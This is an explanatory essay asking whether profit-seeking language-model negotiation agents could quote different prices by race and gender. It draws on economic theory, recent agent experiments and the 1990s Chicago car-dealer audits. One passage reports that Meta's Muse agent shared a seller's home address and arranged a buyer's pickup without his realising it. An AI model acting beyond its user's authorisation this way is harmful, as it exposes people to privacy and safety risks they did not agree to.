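# Will profit-seeking AI negotiators quote people different prices by race and gender?

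## What would it mean for a negotiating program to discriminate?

A negotiation agent is a computer program that makes and answers offers on someone's behalf. Researchers built such programs well before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, but recent ones run on these models and can haggle in ordinary sentences with anyone who can type. A seller agent acts for the seller and a buyer agent for the buyer. When a company uses a seller agent, an old question about human salespeople also applies to the program: do two customers who differ only in race or gender get the same price? In audits of Chicago car dealers from the 1990s, such customers got different prices, and a program doing the dealer's work may or may not repeat the pattern.

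### Dividing the surplus

Suppose a car cost a dealer $20,000 and a buyer would pay up to $22,000 for it. Economists call these figures reservation prices, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay. The buyer's reservation price is also called their willingness to pay. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and determines how they split the $2,000 difference, called the surplus. At $20,500, the dealer gains $500 and the buyer $1,500. At $21,500, the dealer gains $1,500 and the buyer $500. The higher price triples the dealer's markup, the price minus the cost, from 2.5% to 7.5% of cost, but the buyer is still better off accepting it than walking away.

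Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the split as two fractions. If b is the buyer's reservation price, s the seller's and p the price they agree on, the seller's share of the surplus is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s). In the car sale the dealer's share is 25% at $20,500 and 75% at $21,500. If b is lower than s, no price suits both, and the sensible outcome is no sale. (The example simplifies by treating cost as the dealer's reservation price. A dealer who expects another customer tomorrow might well refuse $20,300.)

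Neither side knows the other's limit, so they haggle. The dealer opens high, sees how hard the buyer pushes back and comes down in steps. A buyer who gives in early reveals a high limit and pays more. Economists treat this as a kind of price discrimination, since the seller uses a series of offers to find out what each customer will pay. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated negotiations between five language models and found that the most successful model also opened far above cost and conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the surplus and had the highest rate of completed deals. Its opening price worked as an anchor, an early number that pulls later offers towards it.

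Different prices for different people are therefore normal in haggling, and a price gap alone is not discrimination by race or gender. Whether a gap is discriminatory depends on what causes it.

### How a language model haggles

A language model learns to continue a piece of text by training on a large amount of human writing. To turn one into a negotiating agent, a developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the other party. The prompt gives the model's role, the item, the reservation price and perhaps some tactics. At each turn, the model receives these instructions and the conversation so far, and produces the next move.

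In the simplest version, a move is just a message, such as "I could do $21,200." It can be hard to tell whether a number in a message is a binding offer or a passing remark, so Bergemann and colleagues had their agents bargain through structured actions. One command makes an offer, another accepts or rejects, and others send a message, look up market prices or walk away. Each agent also writes reasoning that its opponent never sees.

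FishBargain, a seller agent that Alibaba researchers built for the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, splits the work further, into three parts (Kong, Han and colleagues, *FishBargain*, 2025). A price extractor works out what the buyer is offering, even when the buyer names a discount instead of a price ("how about 20% off?"). A planner predicts the buyer's next step, picks an action (propose, counter, refuse or close), and adds a persuasive style drawn at random from a list, such as hinting that the item may sell soon. A generator then writes the message. When the action calls for a new price, a small sampling routine draws it from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price.

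A sampling routine like this doesn't need the buyer's name. But the language model still chooses whether to refuse or make a counteroffer, and it could refuse some people more often than others. An audit of only the price formula would miss this.

### Where agents haggle in late 2026

Thousands of individual sellers on Xianyu have tried FishBargain. Its published results, however, come from test dialogues in which another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether a deal had happened and at what price. The full system closed 69% of deals, compared with 55% for a baseline. Its prices were about 15% of the way from the seller's floor to the list price, compared with 5% for the baseline. Kong and colleagues do not break down these results by who the buyer was.

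Meta launched a personal agent called Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta says it can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). That month, a man named Matt Robb let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. His screenshots show it bargaining with a buyer, agreeing on a price, giving out his address and arranging a pickup, but he didn't realise that someone was on the way (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Meta responded that Muse usually asks permission. Robb also thought the price was too low (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*), so the problem wasn't that Muse pursued the seller's profit too aggressively.

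Large companies mostly use negotiating agents to buy from suppliers. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Alibaba's Accio bargains over supplier prices (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*).

The car trade is at an earlier stage. The chief executive of CarEdge, a service for car buyers, told Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, that it offers automated negotiation with dealers. At least one dealership has a chatbot that names prices, but the dealer revoked the chatbot's offer for being too generous, Hughes (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*. Haggling between a buyer's AI agent and a dealer's AI agent is still a forecast. Yossi Levi, founder of the car-trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, expects it by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could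 Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has run experiments that are partly product and partly simulation. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings without human intervention, resulting in 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), did the same with books. The company is still working out what rules such agents should follow. It has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while also considering whether the outcome is fair, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026).

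Most measurements of how these agents bargain come from simulations in which two language models trade imaginary goods and researchers assign their reservation prices. Some simulators are elaborate, such as the one in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which has nine types of market, including a monopoly and one where either party may lie about the goods. Because the researchers know both reservation prices, they can calculate the split exactly, which nobody can do for a live car sale. But the simulated buyers are language models, and human buyers may push back differently.

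### Three ways to seek profit

Here, a profit-seeking agent is a seller agent that earns as much as it can from each deal. An agent can come to do this in three ways.

The obvious way for a company to make a negotiating program seek profit is to write "get the highest price you can" into the system prompt, but how much this achieves is unclear. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than others. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Liang and Xu found a much stronger effect when they gave each agent a number for how much it would lose from delay. That number accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A precise statement of the seller's position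 may affect the outcome more than a request to be tough.

Training is the second way. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets the model negotiate many times, scores each result, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score is profit, the model moves towards whatever tactics earn it, without anyone having to specify them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller trained this way that faced three simulated buyers at once. It picked out the highest opening bid, $10.45, and answered with the full list price of $34.99, writing in its private reasoning that the aim was "to push for profit". Reinforcement learning does not always produce a harder bargainer, though. Bergemann and colleagues first trained models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer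 deals. After reinforcement learning, the models recovered the lost deals but kept less of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to how they set up the reward.

The third way is for a firm to try several versions and keep the one that earns most, which requires neither a greedy prompt nor training. In Liang and Xu's results, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the surplus when selling to other companies' models, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27%. If those shares carried over to the $2,000 in the car example, Gemini would sell at $20,960 and Qwen at $20,540. A dealer who compared a month's earnings from each would keep Gemini, perhaps without asking which customers the extra $420 came from.

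### What counts as discrimination

Writers on unequal prices use several terms that overlap.

| Term | Meaning | In a car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised pricing | Charging each buyer a price based on what the seller knows or infers about that buyer | The agent quotes more to someone who has viewed the same car online five times |
| Animus | Dislike of dealing with a group, which makes a seller treat its members worse even at a cost | A salesman turns down $21,000 from a Black customer, then sells the car to a white one for $20,600 |
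| Statistical discrimination | Using group membership to guess something unseen about a person | The agent opens higher with women, on a guess that women will pay more |
| Disparate treatment | Treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group | Two buyers send the same messages under different names, and the name changes the quote |
| Disparate impact | Unequal results between groups from a rule that does not mention the group | The agent adds $500 in postcodes with few rival dealers, and more Black buyers live there |

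Critics call personalised pricing "surveillance pricing" when it rests on personal data.

One price gap can fall under several of these at once. Suppose a white man and a Black woman send an agent identical messages, and both would pay up to $22,000. The agent quotes him $20,500 and her $21,500. If it inferred her race and gender from her name and set the price accordingly, that is both personalised pricing and disparate treatment. If it used them to guess her reservation price, that is also statistical discrimination, and the guess was wrong, since her limit was the same as his. A human dealer could have produced the same $1,000 gap out of animus, and no one could tell from the two quotes alone whether the cause was animus or statistical discrimination.

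Now suppose the developer removes names, and the agent prices by postcode instead. The postcode may act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about group membership. The same woman may still get the $21,500 quote, but disparate impact now describes this more naturally. Disparate treatment and disparate impact both have legal conditions, and they do not cover every price gap that would interest an economist.

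Some price gaps have nothing to do with the buyer's group. In two runs of Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Anthropic's larger model Opus did the selling and for $38 when the smaller Haiku did. People didn't notice such differences, and their average fairness ratings on a seven-point scale were practically the same for both models. A customer who sees only one price has little chance of spotting an unequal one. Researchers therefore rely on paired audits, in which people or profiles that differ only in group membership approach the same seller.

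### Two routes to an unequal price

A seller agent could quote unequal prices because of the text it learned from. People wrote that text, and it contains their stereotypes about who is rich, who knows about cars and who will give in under pressure. A model that has absorbed these associations may quote a different price after one name than after another, without any calculation that this would raise profit. It can reproduce the prices set by people who disliked certain buyers, whether or not it can dislike anyone itself.

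An agent could also learn to discriminate by pursuing profit, even if it started with no stereotypes. It could try out prices on thousands of customers, and training would reinforce whatever made money. If a name or a turn of phrase helps predict who will accept $21,500, the agent could profit from using it.

Price disparities that come from associations the model has absorbed should appear in its first offer, before any further training, and should follow the stereotype even where that loses the seller money. Disparities that the agent discovers by pursuing profit need feedback from actual sales and should grow as training continues. They should also follow buyers' actual behaviour, so they could disadvantage a group that the stereotypes favour.

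In practice the routes can merge. An agent told to maximise profit has to guess the buyer's limit, and in a first conversation with a stranger it may have only the associations from its training text to go on. A firm that keeps the version that earns the most could end up with one whose stereotypes happened to raise profits, even if nobody had looked for them.

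## What did audits of human sellers find?

The law professor Ian Ayres began the car audits with a pilot study published in 1991. He found that Chicago dealers offered white men substantially better prices on identical cars than they offered Black people and women. Ayres then ran a larger test with Peter Siegelman of the American Bar Foundation. Their 1995 paper, *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, covers 306 visits to Chicago-area dealerships.

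### How the Chicago tests worked

Ayres and Siegelman sent a pair of testers to each of 153 randomly chosen dealerships. The two testers went separately, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model of car. One was always a white man. The other was a white woman in 53 of the pairs, a Black woman in 60 and a Black man in 40. Ayres and Siegelman used 38 testers in all, assigned them to dealerships at random, randomized the order of their visits and changed the pairings from one dealership to the next.

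The testers had to seem alike to salespeople except in race and gender. All were 28 to 32 years old, had three or four years of higher education, and were of average attractiveness in the researchers' judgment. They drove similar rented cars and wore similar "yuppie" sportswear. If asked, they gave matching answers about their job, such as systems analyst at a large bank, and their address, in a prosperous part of Chicago. Each tester also volunteered early that they could arrange their own financing, so the dealer had no reason to charge more for the risk of an unpaid loan.

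Then they followed a script. Testers settled quickly on one car and waited for the salesperson to name a price, asking for one if five minutes went by. After another five minutes they made a counteroffer equal to the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. If the salesperson came down, the tester applied one of two rules:

- **Split the difference.** The next offer was halfway between the tester's last offer and the dealer's. A tester who had offered $10,000 and heard $12,000 in reply would offer $11,000.
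- **Fixed concessions.** The tester moved up by 20% of the gap between their own last offer and the sticker price, whatever the dealer did. With a sticker price of $13,000, a tester at $10,000 would go to $10,600 and then to $11,080.

The visit ended when the dealer refused to keep bargaining or tried to accept the tester's offer. If the dealer tried to accept, the tester said they needed to think about it and left without buying the car.

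The testers trained for two days, memorising the script and getting used to long silences. The researchers told them only that the study was about how sellers negotiate, so they did not know that it was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer. This matters because a tester who expects bad treatment may bargain in a way that invites it.

### What the dealers quoted

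Ayres and Siegelman measured each offer by the dealer's profit on it, after the estimated cost of the car and its options.

| Testers | Visits | Average profit on first offer | Average profit on final offer | Final markup over cost | Final gap to white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | 5.2% | – |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | 6.0% | $92 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | 8.9% | $411 |
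| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | 14.6% | $1,101 |

(The paper prints a final gap of $246 and a markup of 7.2% for Black women. Both look like misprints, since the averages beside them differ by $411 and the paper's regressions imply a markup of 8.9%.)

The gaps for Black men and Black women are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce gaps this large less than one time in twenty. The $92 gap for white women is not significant and could easily be due to chance.

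Haggling did not bring the prices closer together, even though every tester pushed back in the same way. On average, white men talked the dealer's profit down by 45%, white women by 42%, Black women by 27% and Black men by 15%, although Black men had started from the highest price and so had the most room to come down. These differences in concessions are not statistically significant on their own. Ayres and Siegelman also compared testers only with their partners at the same dealership, which removes any difference between cheap and expensive dealers. On that measure, the gap for Black men was $1,061 at both the start and the end of bargaining, and the gap for Black women grew from $281 to $405.

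A few extreme cases can distort an average, so it also helps to count how often the white man got the better final offer. He did in 85% of his pairings with Black men, 62% with Black women and 57% with white women. The paper marks even the last figure as significant, but it amounts to 30 pairs out of 53, and a fair coin tossed 53 times gives 30 or more heads about one time in five. When the white man got the better offer, the difference averaged nearly $900, compared with only $167 when his partner did.

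In 43.5% of all pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man, before any haggling, was lower than the final offer to his partner. The partners' visits lasted 40 minutes on average.

Ayres and Siegelman checked several other explanations. Neither the bargaining rule nor the tester's experience made much difference to the price, and dealers did not steer some groups towards cars with more expensive options. Dealers asked whichever tester came first for about $200 more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and because the order was random it should not have favoured either group.

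A more serious worry is that only five of the testers were Black men, so one or two unusually weak bargainers could have distorted the average. The researchers checked whether results clustered by individual tester. They found no significant clustering in three of four versions of the analysis, and in the fourth, adjusting for it barely changed the estimates. With only five people, though, the check could miss a fair amount of clustering.

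### The pilot had a different order

Ayres (1995), in *Further Evidence of Discrimination in New Car Negotiations*, reports that dealers in the 1991 pilot asked white women for markups 40% higher than white men's, Black men for more than twice the white men's markup, and Black women for more than three times. In the larger study, the dealer's profit on the final offer was 1.2 times as high for white women as for white men, 1.7 times as high for Black women and 3 times as high for Black men.

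In both studies, sellers offered white men the lowest prices, white women slightly higher ones, and Black testers much higher ones. Black women did worst in the first study, a pilot, while Black men did worst in the larger second study. In the pilot, women and Black testers also did worse with salespeople of their own race and gender, and got their best deals, on average, from white men. The larger study found no such pattern.

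So it is safer to rely on the finding that dealers quoted Black testers more than white men than on the exact size of either gap, or on which group fared worst. The ranking may depend on who the testers happened to be. It would also be risky to build a theory on it. A story about how dealers see Black men in particular would fit the second study and not the first. (Ayres and Siegelman themselves lean towards the view that dealers were guessing at reservation prices, without ruling out animus.)

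### Could the testers have caused the gap?

Siegelman himself and the economist James Heckman raised the most basic objection in 1992. They pointed out that a paired audit is not a true experiment, because researchers cannot assign race at random. In a drug trial, a coin flip can decide who gets the pill, and with enough patients the two groups will be alike in every other way. In an audit, the Black and white testers are different people, and researchers can match them only on characteristics they have thought of. If the Black testers also happened to be shyer, dealers may have reacted to the shyness.

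Ayres and Siegelman reply that matching testers is much easier for a car sale, which is a one-off transaction, than for a job or a flat. Any leftover differences would also have to line up with race and be worth about $1,000 a car. The first offers are good evidence for their view, because dealers named those prices before the testers had made any counteroffer, and they already quoted Black men $935 more than white men. Salespeople could still have reacted to something they noticed in the first few minutes, such as posture or accent, but that would probably explain only some of the gap.

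The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) also accepts that experimenters cannot assign a participant's race. It still rates experiments as more credible than other methods for measuring the effect of race in one place and population, but warns that the results may not apply elsewhere.

Heckman and Siegelman also raised a more technical problem, which applies mainly to hiring. Suppose employers call back everyone above some standard, and one group varies more than the other in qualities the researchers have not matched. If the researchers give all their applicants credentials slightly below the standard, more people from the more varied group will meet it. If the credentials are slightly above, more people from that group will fall short. The audit would then find a difference even if employers applied the same standard to everyone. Car prices are less exposed to this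 problem because the outcome is an amount of money rather than a yes-or-no decision.

Another objection is that the testers never bought anything, so the audit recorded offers rather than sales. Dealers tried to accept an offer in 26% of visits by white men, compared with 15% of visits by everyone else. The other visits ended with the dealer refusing to bargain further, and a real customer might have got a better price by coming back the next day. But the difference in acceptance rates could also mean that the audit understates the gap. When a dealer accepts an offer, we learn only that the dealer would have sold at that price, and perhaps for less. Since dealers tried to accept offers from white men more often, the lowest price available to white men may have been further below the recorded one.

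There is also a little evidence from completed sales. Ayres later studied transactions at a single dealer and found that Black buyers paid $400 to $500 more, according to *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2002). That is close to the gap for Black women in the audit and much smaller than the gap for Black men, though a single dealer may not be typical.

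I find the objection about the script harder to dismiss.

Buyers need to do research to open with an offer at the dealer's own cost, and many may not. Ayres and Siegelman acknowledge that their script may be atypical and that Black and white customers may bargain differently in ordinary life. If so, the real gap could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. The audit shows how dealers treat people who behave identically, so finding out what ordinary customers pay takes a different kind of data.

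### What ordinary buyers paid

Goldberg (1996), in *Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases*, studied 1,279 new-car purchases from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a US government survey of household spending. She compared the discounts that buyers of the same kind of car received, adjusting for factors such as age, income and region, and found no significant difference by race or gender. Discounts did vary with the circumstances of the purchase, such as whether the buyer was trading in an old car, borrowing through the dealer or buying for the first time.

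Lecture notes from NYU Stern reproduce Goldberg's estimates. On average, minority buyers got discounts $275 smaller than comparable white buyers did, with a margin of error of roughly $520 either way. Women's discounts were $130 smaller, and neither difference was statistically significant. A gap as large as the $411 average for Black women in Chicago falls within the margin for minority buyers, though one as large as the $1,101 average for Black men there falls well outside it. Goldberg's finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker evidence of equal prices than it sounds.

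Her more interesting finding is that discounts varied more among minority buyers than among white buyers. At the low end (the 10th percentile of discounts), minority buyers got $784 less off than white buyers. At the high end (the 90th percentile), they got $453 more off, although this difference falls just short of significance. At the median, the difference was only $49. Some minority buyers paid a great deal and others got bargains, and the two roughly cancelled out.

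Goldberg uses this spread to reconcile her results with the audit. If reservation prices vary more among minority buyers, a dealer has reason to open higher with them, even if their average is the same as white buyers'. Suppose each car costs the dealer $20,000 and every white customer would pay up to $21,000. Half of the Black customers would pay up to $21,500, and the other half only $20,500. The dealer opens at $21,000 with white customers, who accept. The dealer opens at $21,500 with Black customers and comes down to $20,500 for those who refuse. Both groups pay $21,000 on average, so a survey of sales would show only a wider spread among Black buyers, while an audit of opening offers would show a $500 gap.

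In this example the dealer still treats people differently by race, even though the average prices are equal. Half of the Black customers pay $500 more than any white customer does.

The reconciliation also explains first offers better than final ones. According to the NYU Stern notes, the gap in Chicago was about as large at the end of the haggling as at the start, which "should worry" students. If dealers opened high only to find the few Black customers who would pay, they should have come down a long way for testers who resisted, but they came down least for Black men. One possible reason is that the script had testers raise their offers at every step, which may have looked like a willingness to pay. Real customers with a low limit could have walked out and tried another dealer. The lecturer guesses that groups bargain differently, so the same words may not have the same effect coming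 from different people.

Studies of larger datasets did find a gap in average prices. Scott Morton and colleagues analysed 671,468 purchases from 1999 and early 2000 and found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2.1% more than white buyers for identical cars, or almost $500. Women paid about $100 more. Differences in income, education and ease of shopping around accounted for about 65% of the minority premium. Goldberg's sample may have been too small to detect a $500 gap, which would have been within her margin of error.

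Chandra, Gulati and Sallee (2017) also found that some demographic groups consistently paid more than others. Prices varied widely overall. For the same model and trim in the same state, the dealer's margin was almost $1,200 higher at the 75th percentile than at the 25th, a gap about as large as the average margin.

Audits of dealers have continued on a small scale. For the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Discrimination When Buying a Car* (2018), eight pairs of testers, one white and one non-white, visited dealerships in Virginia. The researchers did not try to match the partners this time, and the non-white tester had the higher credit score in every pair and the higher income in seven. Five of the non-white testers were still offered worse terms, which would have cost them an average of $2,662.56 more than their white partners, according to CBS News' *Car buyers beware* (2018). Eight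 pairs are too few to show how common this is, and the dollar figure is not comparable with the Chicago gaps because this audit covered loans.

### Changing only the hand in the photograph

A program that haggles by text has far less information about a customer than a car salesman does. Experiments with online listings tested whether people treat each other differently when they have similarly little information. The roles were reversed in these experiments, with researchers selling and members of the public deciding what to offer.

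In *The Visible Hand*, Doleac and Stein (2010) posted about 1,200 advertisements for new iPod Nano music players over a year, on local classified sites in about 300 areas across the United States. Each advertisement had a photograph of a man's hand holding the iPod in its box. The hand was dark-skinned, light-skinned, or light-skinned with a wrist tattoo. The researchers randomly assigned the type of hand, the asking price (three levels) and the quality of the text (two levels), and negotiated with buyers by email.

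This design avoids most of the problems with human testers. Doleac and Stein argue that researchers can never match actors perfectly, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may influence its results. The testers in the Chicago study did not know its purpose, but they still could not be matched perfectly. With photographs, there are no differences in how testers speak, and researchers can keep the rest of the advertisement exactly the same.

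Sellers with dark-skinned hands received fewer offers, and the offers were 11% lower on average. Buyers' emails to them also showed less trust. The researchers had included white sellers with tattoos as a group that buyers might find suspicious. These sellers also received fewer and lower offers. Black sellers did particularly badly in places with few competing buyers.

Some buyers may have drawn conclusions from the seller's choice to show a hand, since only about 16% of the iPod advertisements with personal photos on these sites did so. All the hands were men's, so the experiment did not test the effect of gender. Names, the usual alternative, have a bigger problem because they convey more than a hand does about things other than race. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or white names, and the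 Black names got a third fewer callbacks. Employers may have taken a name like Lakisha as a sign of social class as well as race.

In *Race effects on eBay*, Ayres, Banaji and Jolls (2015) auctioned baseball cards using the same kind of photograph. Cards held in a dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% less ($0.90) than cards held in a light-skinned one. The amounts are tiny, but these were completed sales, so the objection that nobody bought anything does not apply. Fear of robbery also cannot explain the result, as it might for the iPod buyers, who expected to meet a stranger. Doleac and Stein note that eBay bidders never expect to meet the seller and that the site insures their purchases.

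## Why might a seller without prejudice quote some groups higher prices?

Economists have two main explanations for price gaps like the ones in Chicago. One is animus, which Gary Becker described in 1957: prejudiced sellers charge members of a group more to make up for having to deal with them. The other is statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps set out in 1972. In a car sale, the seller would guess the most a customer is willing to pay based on race or gender. Ayres and Siegelman searched their records for signs of either.

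### Prejudice or guesswork in Chicago

Prejudice could come from a dealership's owner, its salespeople or its other customers. Black testers did not get better prices at minority-owned dealerships, as they should have if white owners were the problem. But the researchers could identify only nine Black-owned dealerships, and a Black owner might charge Black customers what other dealers charge them. Nearly a quarter of the salespeople were not white men. Ayres and Siegelman doubt that an owner willing to work with these salespeople every day would want an extra $500 to sell a car to a similar customer.

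The salesperson's own race and gender made no significant difference. Black testers did no worse with white salespeople, and women did no worse with salesmen. White men also had the shortest visits, averaging 36 minutes, compared with 41 for everyone else, which would be surprising if salespeople disliked spending time with the other testers.

This is decent evidence against Becker's kind of animus, in which sellers charge more to make up for contact with people they dislike, but weaker evidence against spite. A salesperson who enjoyed overcharging Black customers might gladly spend an extra five minutes doing it, and Ayres and Siegelman accept that some dealers may have liked wasting these customers' time.

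Salespeople try to guess what a customer will pay from their clothes, their current car and their answers to casual questions, which they call "qualifying the buyer". The Chicago dealers were more than 2.5 times as likely to ask testers who weren't white men how they had got to the dealership as to ask white men. The answer would help a dealer guess whether the customer could easily drive on to a competitor. Testers who revealed that they had no car got prices $127 higher, and those who mentioned visiting other dealers got prices $122 lower, but either difference could be due to chance.

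The best clue is that dealers opened at the sticker price with only 9% of white male testers but 29% of the others, perhaps because they expected white men to know that they could haggle. In a survey by the Consumer Federation of America, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents thought the sticker price was not negotiable. A dealer has little to lose by opening at the sticker price with someone who believes it is fixed. But the survey covered the general public, and people shopping for a car may have known more.

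The suburban results don't fit this explanation. Few Black people lived in the Chicago suburbs, so a Black customer at a suburban dealership had probably travelled a long way and was presumably willing to shop around. A dealer who cared only about reservation prices should have offered that customer a better deal. Black testers got no better deals there, and may have got slightly worse ones. Dealers' final offers to them were also about $600 higher in all-white neighbourhoods than in all-Black ones, which is what we would expect if dealers worried about how white customers would react. Neither difference is statistically significant. In about 4% of the tests, dealers made openly hostile remarks about race or gender.

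Ayres and Siegelman conclude that statistical discrimination may be the better explanation, but they decline to settle on one theory. The causes may reinforce each other. For example, a dealer who dislikes Black customers may also be quick to believe that they are bad at haggling.

Later researchers tried to separate the causes with experiments. List (2004) studied haggling over sports cards in *The nature and extent of discrimination in the marketplace*, using data from more than 1,100 people. Minorities got worse first and final offers, which List attributes to statistical discrimination rather than animus. Castillo, Petrie and colleagues studied haggling over taxi fares in Lima in *Gender Differences in Bargaining Outcomes*. Drivers quoted men higher opening prices than women and turned them down more often. The gender gap disappeared when passengers signaled how much they valued the ride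 before bargaining, which should not have happened if drivers simply disliked dealing with men.

### How a group with less to spend can get the higher price

Black and female buyers are poorer on average than white men, but a dealer might still guess that they will pay more, partly because someone with less money may also know less about car prices or find it harder to visit several dealers. Even if a group's members would pay less on average, a dealer could have reason to charge them more if the amounts they would pay vary more widely. Goldberg found that discounts did vary more among minority buyers.

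Suppose a dealer has 100 customers from each of two groups and can quote each group only one price. In group A, 90 buyers would accept a markup of up to $600 and 10 would accept up to $1,500. In group B, 70 would accept up to $200 and 30 up to $1,500. The average limit is $690 in group A and $590 in group B.

| Markup | Profit from group A | Profit from group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
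| $600 | $60,000 | $18,000 | $78,000 |
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |

The best price for group A is $600, since a higher price would drive away 90 buyers to earn more from the other 10. The best price for group B is $1,500, since the dealer earns more by charging 30 buyers as much as possible than by lowering the price enough to keep the 70 with low limits. With a separate price for each group, the dealer makes $105,000. If everyone had to be charged the same price, the best would be $600, and profit would fall to $78,000.

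The $27,000 difference comes entirely from the 30 buyers in group B who pay $1,500 instead of $600. Group A pays the same either way. The other 70 people in group B, who have the lowest limits, don't get a car in either case.

### When group membership adds nothing

The general rule needs a little notation. Let c be the seller's cost, v the buyer's reservation price and g the buyer's group. A seller who can name only one price should choose the p that maximises

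(p − c) × Pr(v ≥ p | g)

The first part is the profit on a sale, and the second is the probability that a buyer from group g would pay at least p. A higher price increases the profit but may reduce the probability. The formula doesn't include the group's average reservation price, so group B could have the lower average and still get the higher price.

Usually the seller knows other things too, such as whether the buyer has visited a competitor. Call this information x. The probability becomes Pr(v ≥ p | g, x), and group membership adds nothing if

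Pr(v ≥ p | g, x) = Pr(v ≥ p | x)

at every price. In other words, once the seller knows x, learning the buyer's group would not change the guess about what the buyer will pay. The Lima experiment is a real case of something close to this. Gender affected the fare until drivers had a better clue to what the passenger would pay.

A seller in this position has no profit motive to consider race or gender, but average prices can still differ between groups. Suppose buyers who have visited another dealer will accept a markup of up to $500, and buyers who haven't will accept up to $1,000, whatever their group. The dealer charges each buyer the highest markup they will accept. If 80% of group A has visited another dealer but only 40% of group B has, group A pays an average markup of $600 and group B pays $800.

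A survey of this dealer's sales would find a $200 gap, but a paired audit would find nothing wrong, because two testers who gave the same answer about other dealers would get the same price. Scott Morton and colleagues found a price difference among real car buyers that may be largely of this kind. Income, education and search costs explained most of it, and the researchers found no evidence of statistical discrimination by race. But the Chicago testers gave matching answers and still got different prices. Either the dealers thought they could infer something more from race, or they had some other motive.

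Gillis (2025), in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*, argues that when lenders set rates by willingness to pay, women and racial minorities pay more, regardless of how likely they are to default. For example, a lender that matches prices cuts its rate only for borrowers who bring in a competitor's better offer. The policy is the same for everyone, but people who don't shop around pay more. Gillis points out that past discrimination is often why these borrowers will accept a high rate, and that the high rate itself can push them into default.

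Gillis is responding to Oren Bar-Gill, Cass Sunstein and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, who expect algorithms in consumer markets to reduce race and sex discrimination more often than not. Both views could be right. A program with detailed data on each buyer may have no use for race, so it stops treating otherwise identical people differently by race, while the average price gap between groups stays the same or grows. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests language models as merchants that tailor a product and price to each customer. It does not cover customers' identity, but it warns that clusters of similar customers can correspond to protected groups in real markets.

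### What haggling changes

So far the seller has named one price and stuck to it. The dealer in the two-group example could instead haggle, opening at a markup of $1,500 with everybody, then coming down to $600 and finally to $200 for those who refuse. If haggling cost nothing and buyers accepted the first price within their limit, the dealer would sell to all 200 people at the most each would pay, for a profit of $128,000, without needing to know anyone's group.

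Real buyers know that dealers come down, so some will hold out. Suppose that when a group B buyer refuses the opening price, the dealer drops to $200 with probability q and otherwise ends the talks. For a buyer with a $1,500 limit, holding out is worth $1,300 × q on average, so the highest opening markup this buyer will accept is $1,500 − $1,300q. The dealer's profit from group B is then

30 × (1,500 − 1,300q) + 70 × 200q = 45,000 − 25,000q

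Profit is highest when q is zero, which means that the dealer should never come down. For group A, where the drop would be to $600, the same reasoning gives

10 × (1,500 − 900q) + 90 × 600q = 15,000 + 45,000q

Profit is now highest when q is one, so the dealer should always come down. The same guess about reservation prices can therefore lead a dealer to open higher with one group and also concede less to it. This could help explain why Chicago dealers conceded least to Black men. The arithmetic assumes that the dealer can hold out for $1,500 and let a customer leave, even when a $200 markup would still be profitable. Many salespeople on commission probably can't do that.

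Haggling also makes a seller's motives harder to identify. Ayres and Siegelman note that either animus or a guess about the most a customer would pay could lead to a higher take-it-or-leave-it offer, but that the effects of each become "much murkier" once the two sides trade offers. A dealer who concedes slowly may be hostile, or may just expect the customer to give in.

### Does competition remove discrimination?

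Becker argued that competition should reduce discrimination over time. If one dealer wants an extra $500 to sell to Black customers because of prejudice, a dealer without that prejudice can charge them $400 less and still make more than usual on each sale. Prejudiced dealers would lose business until they changed or closed.

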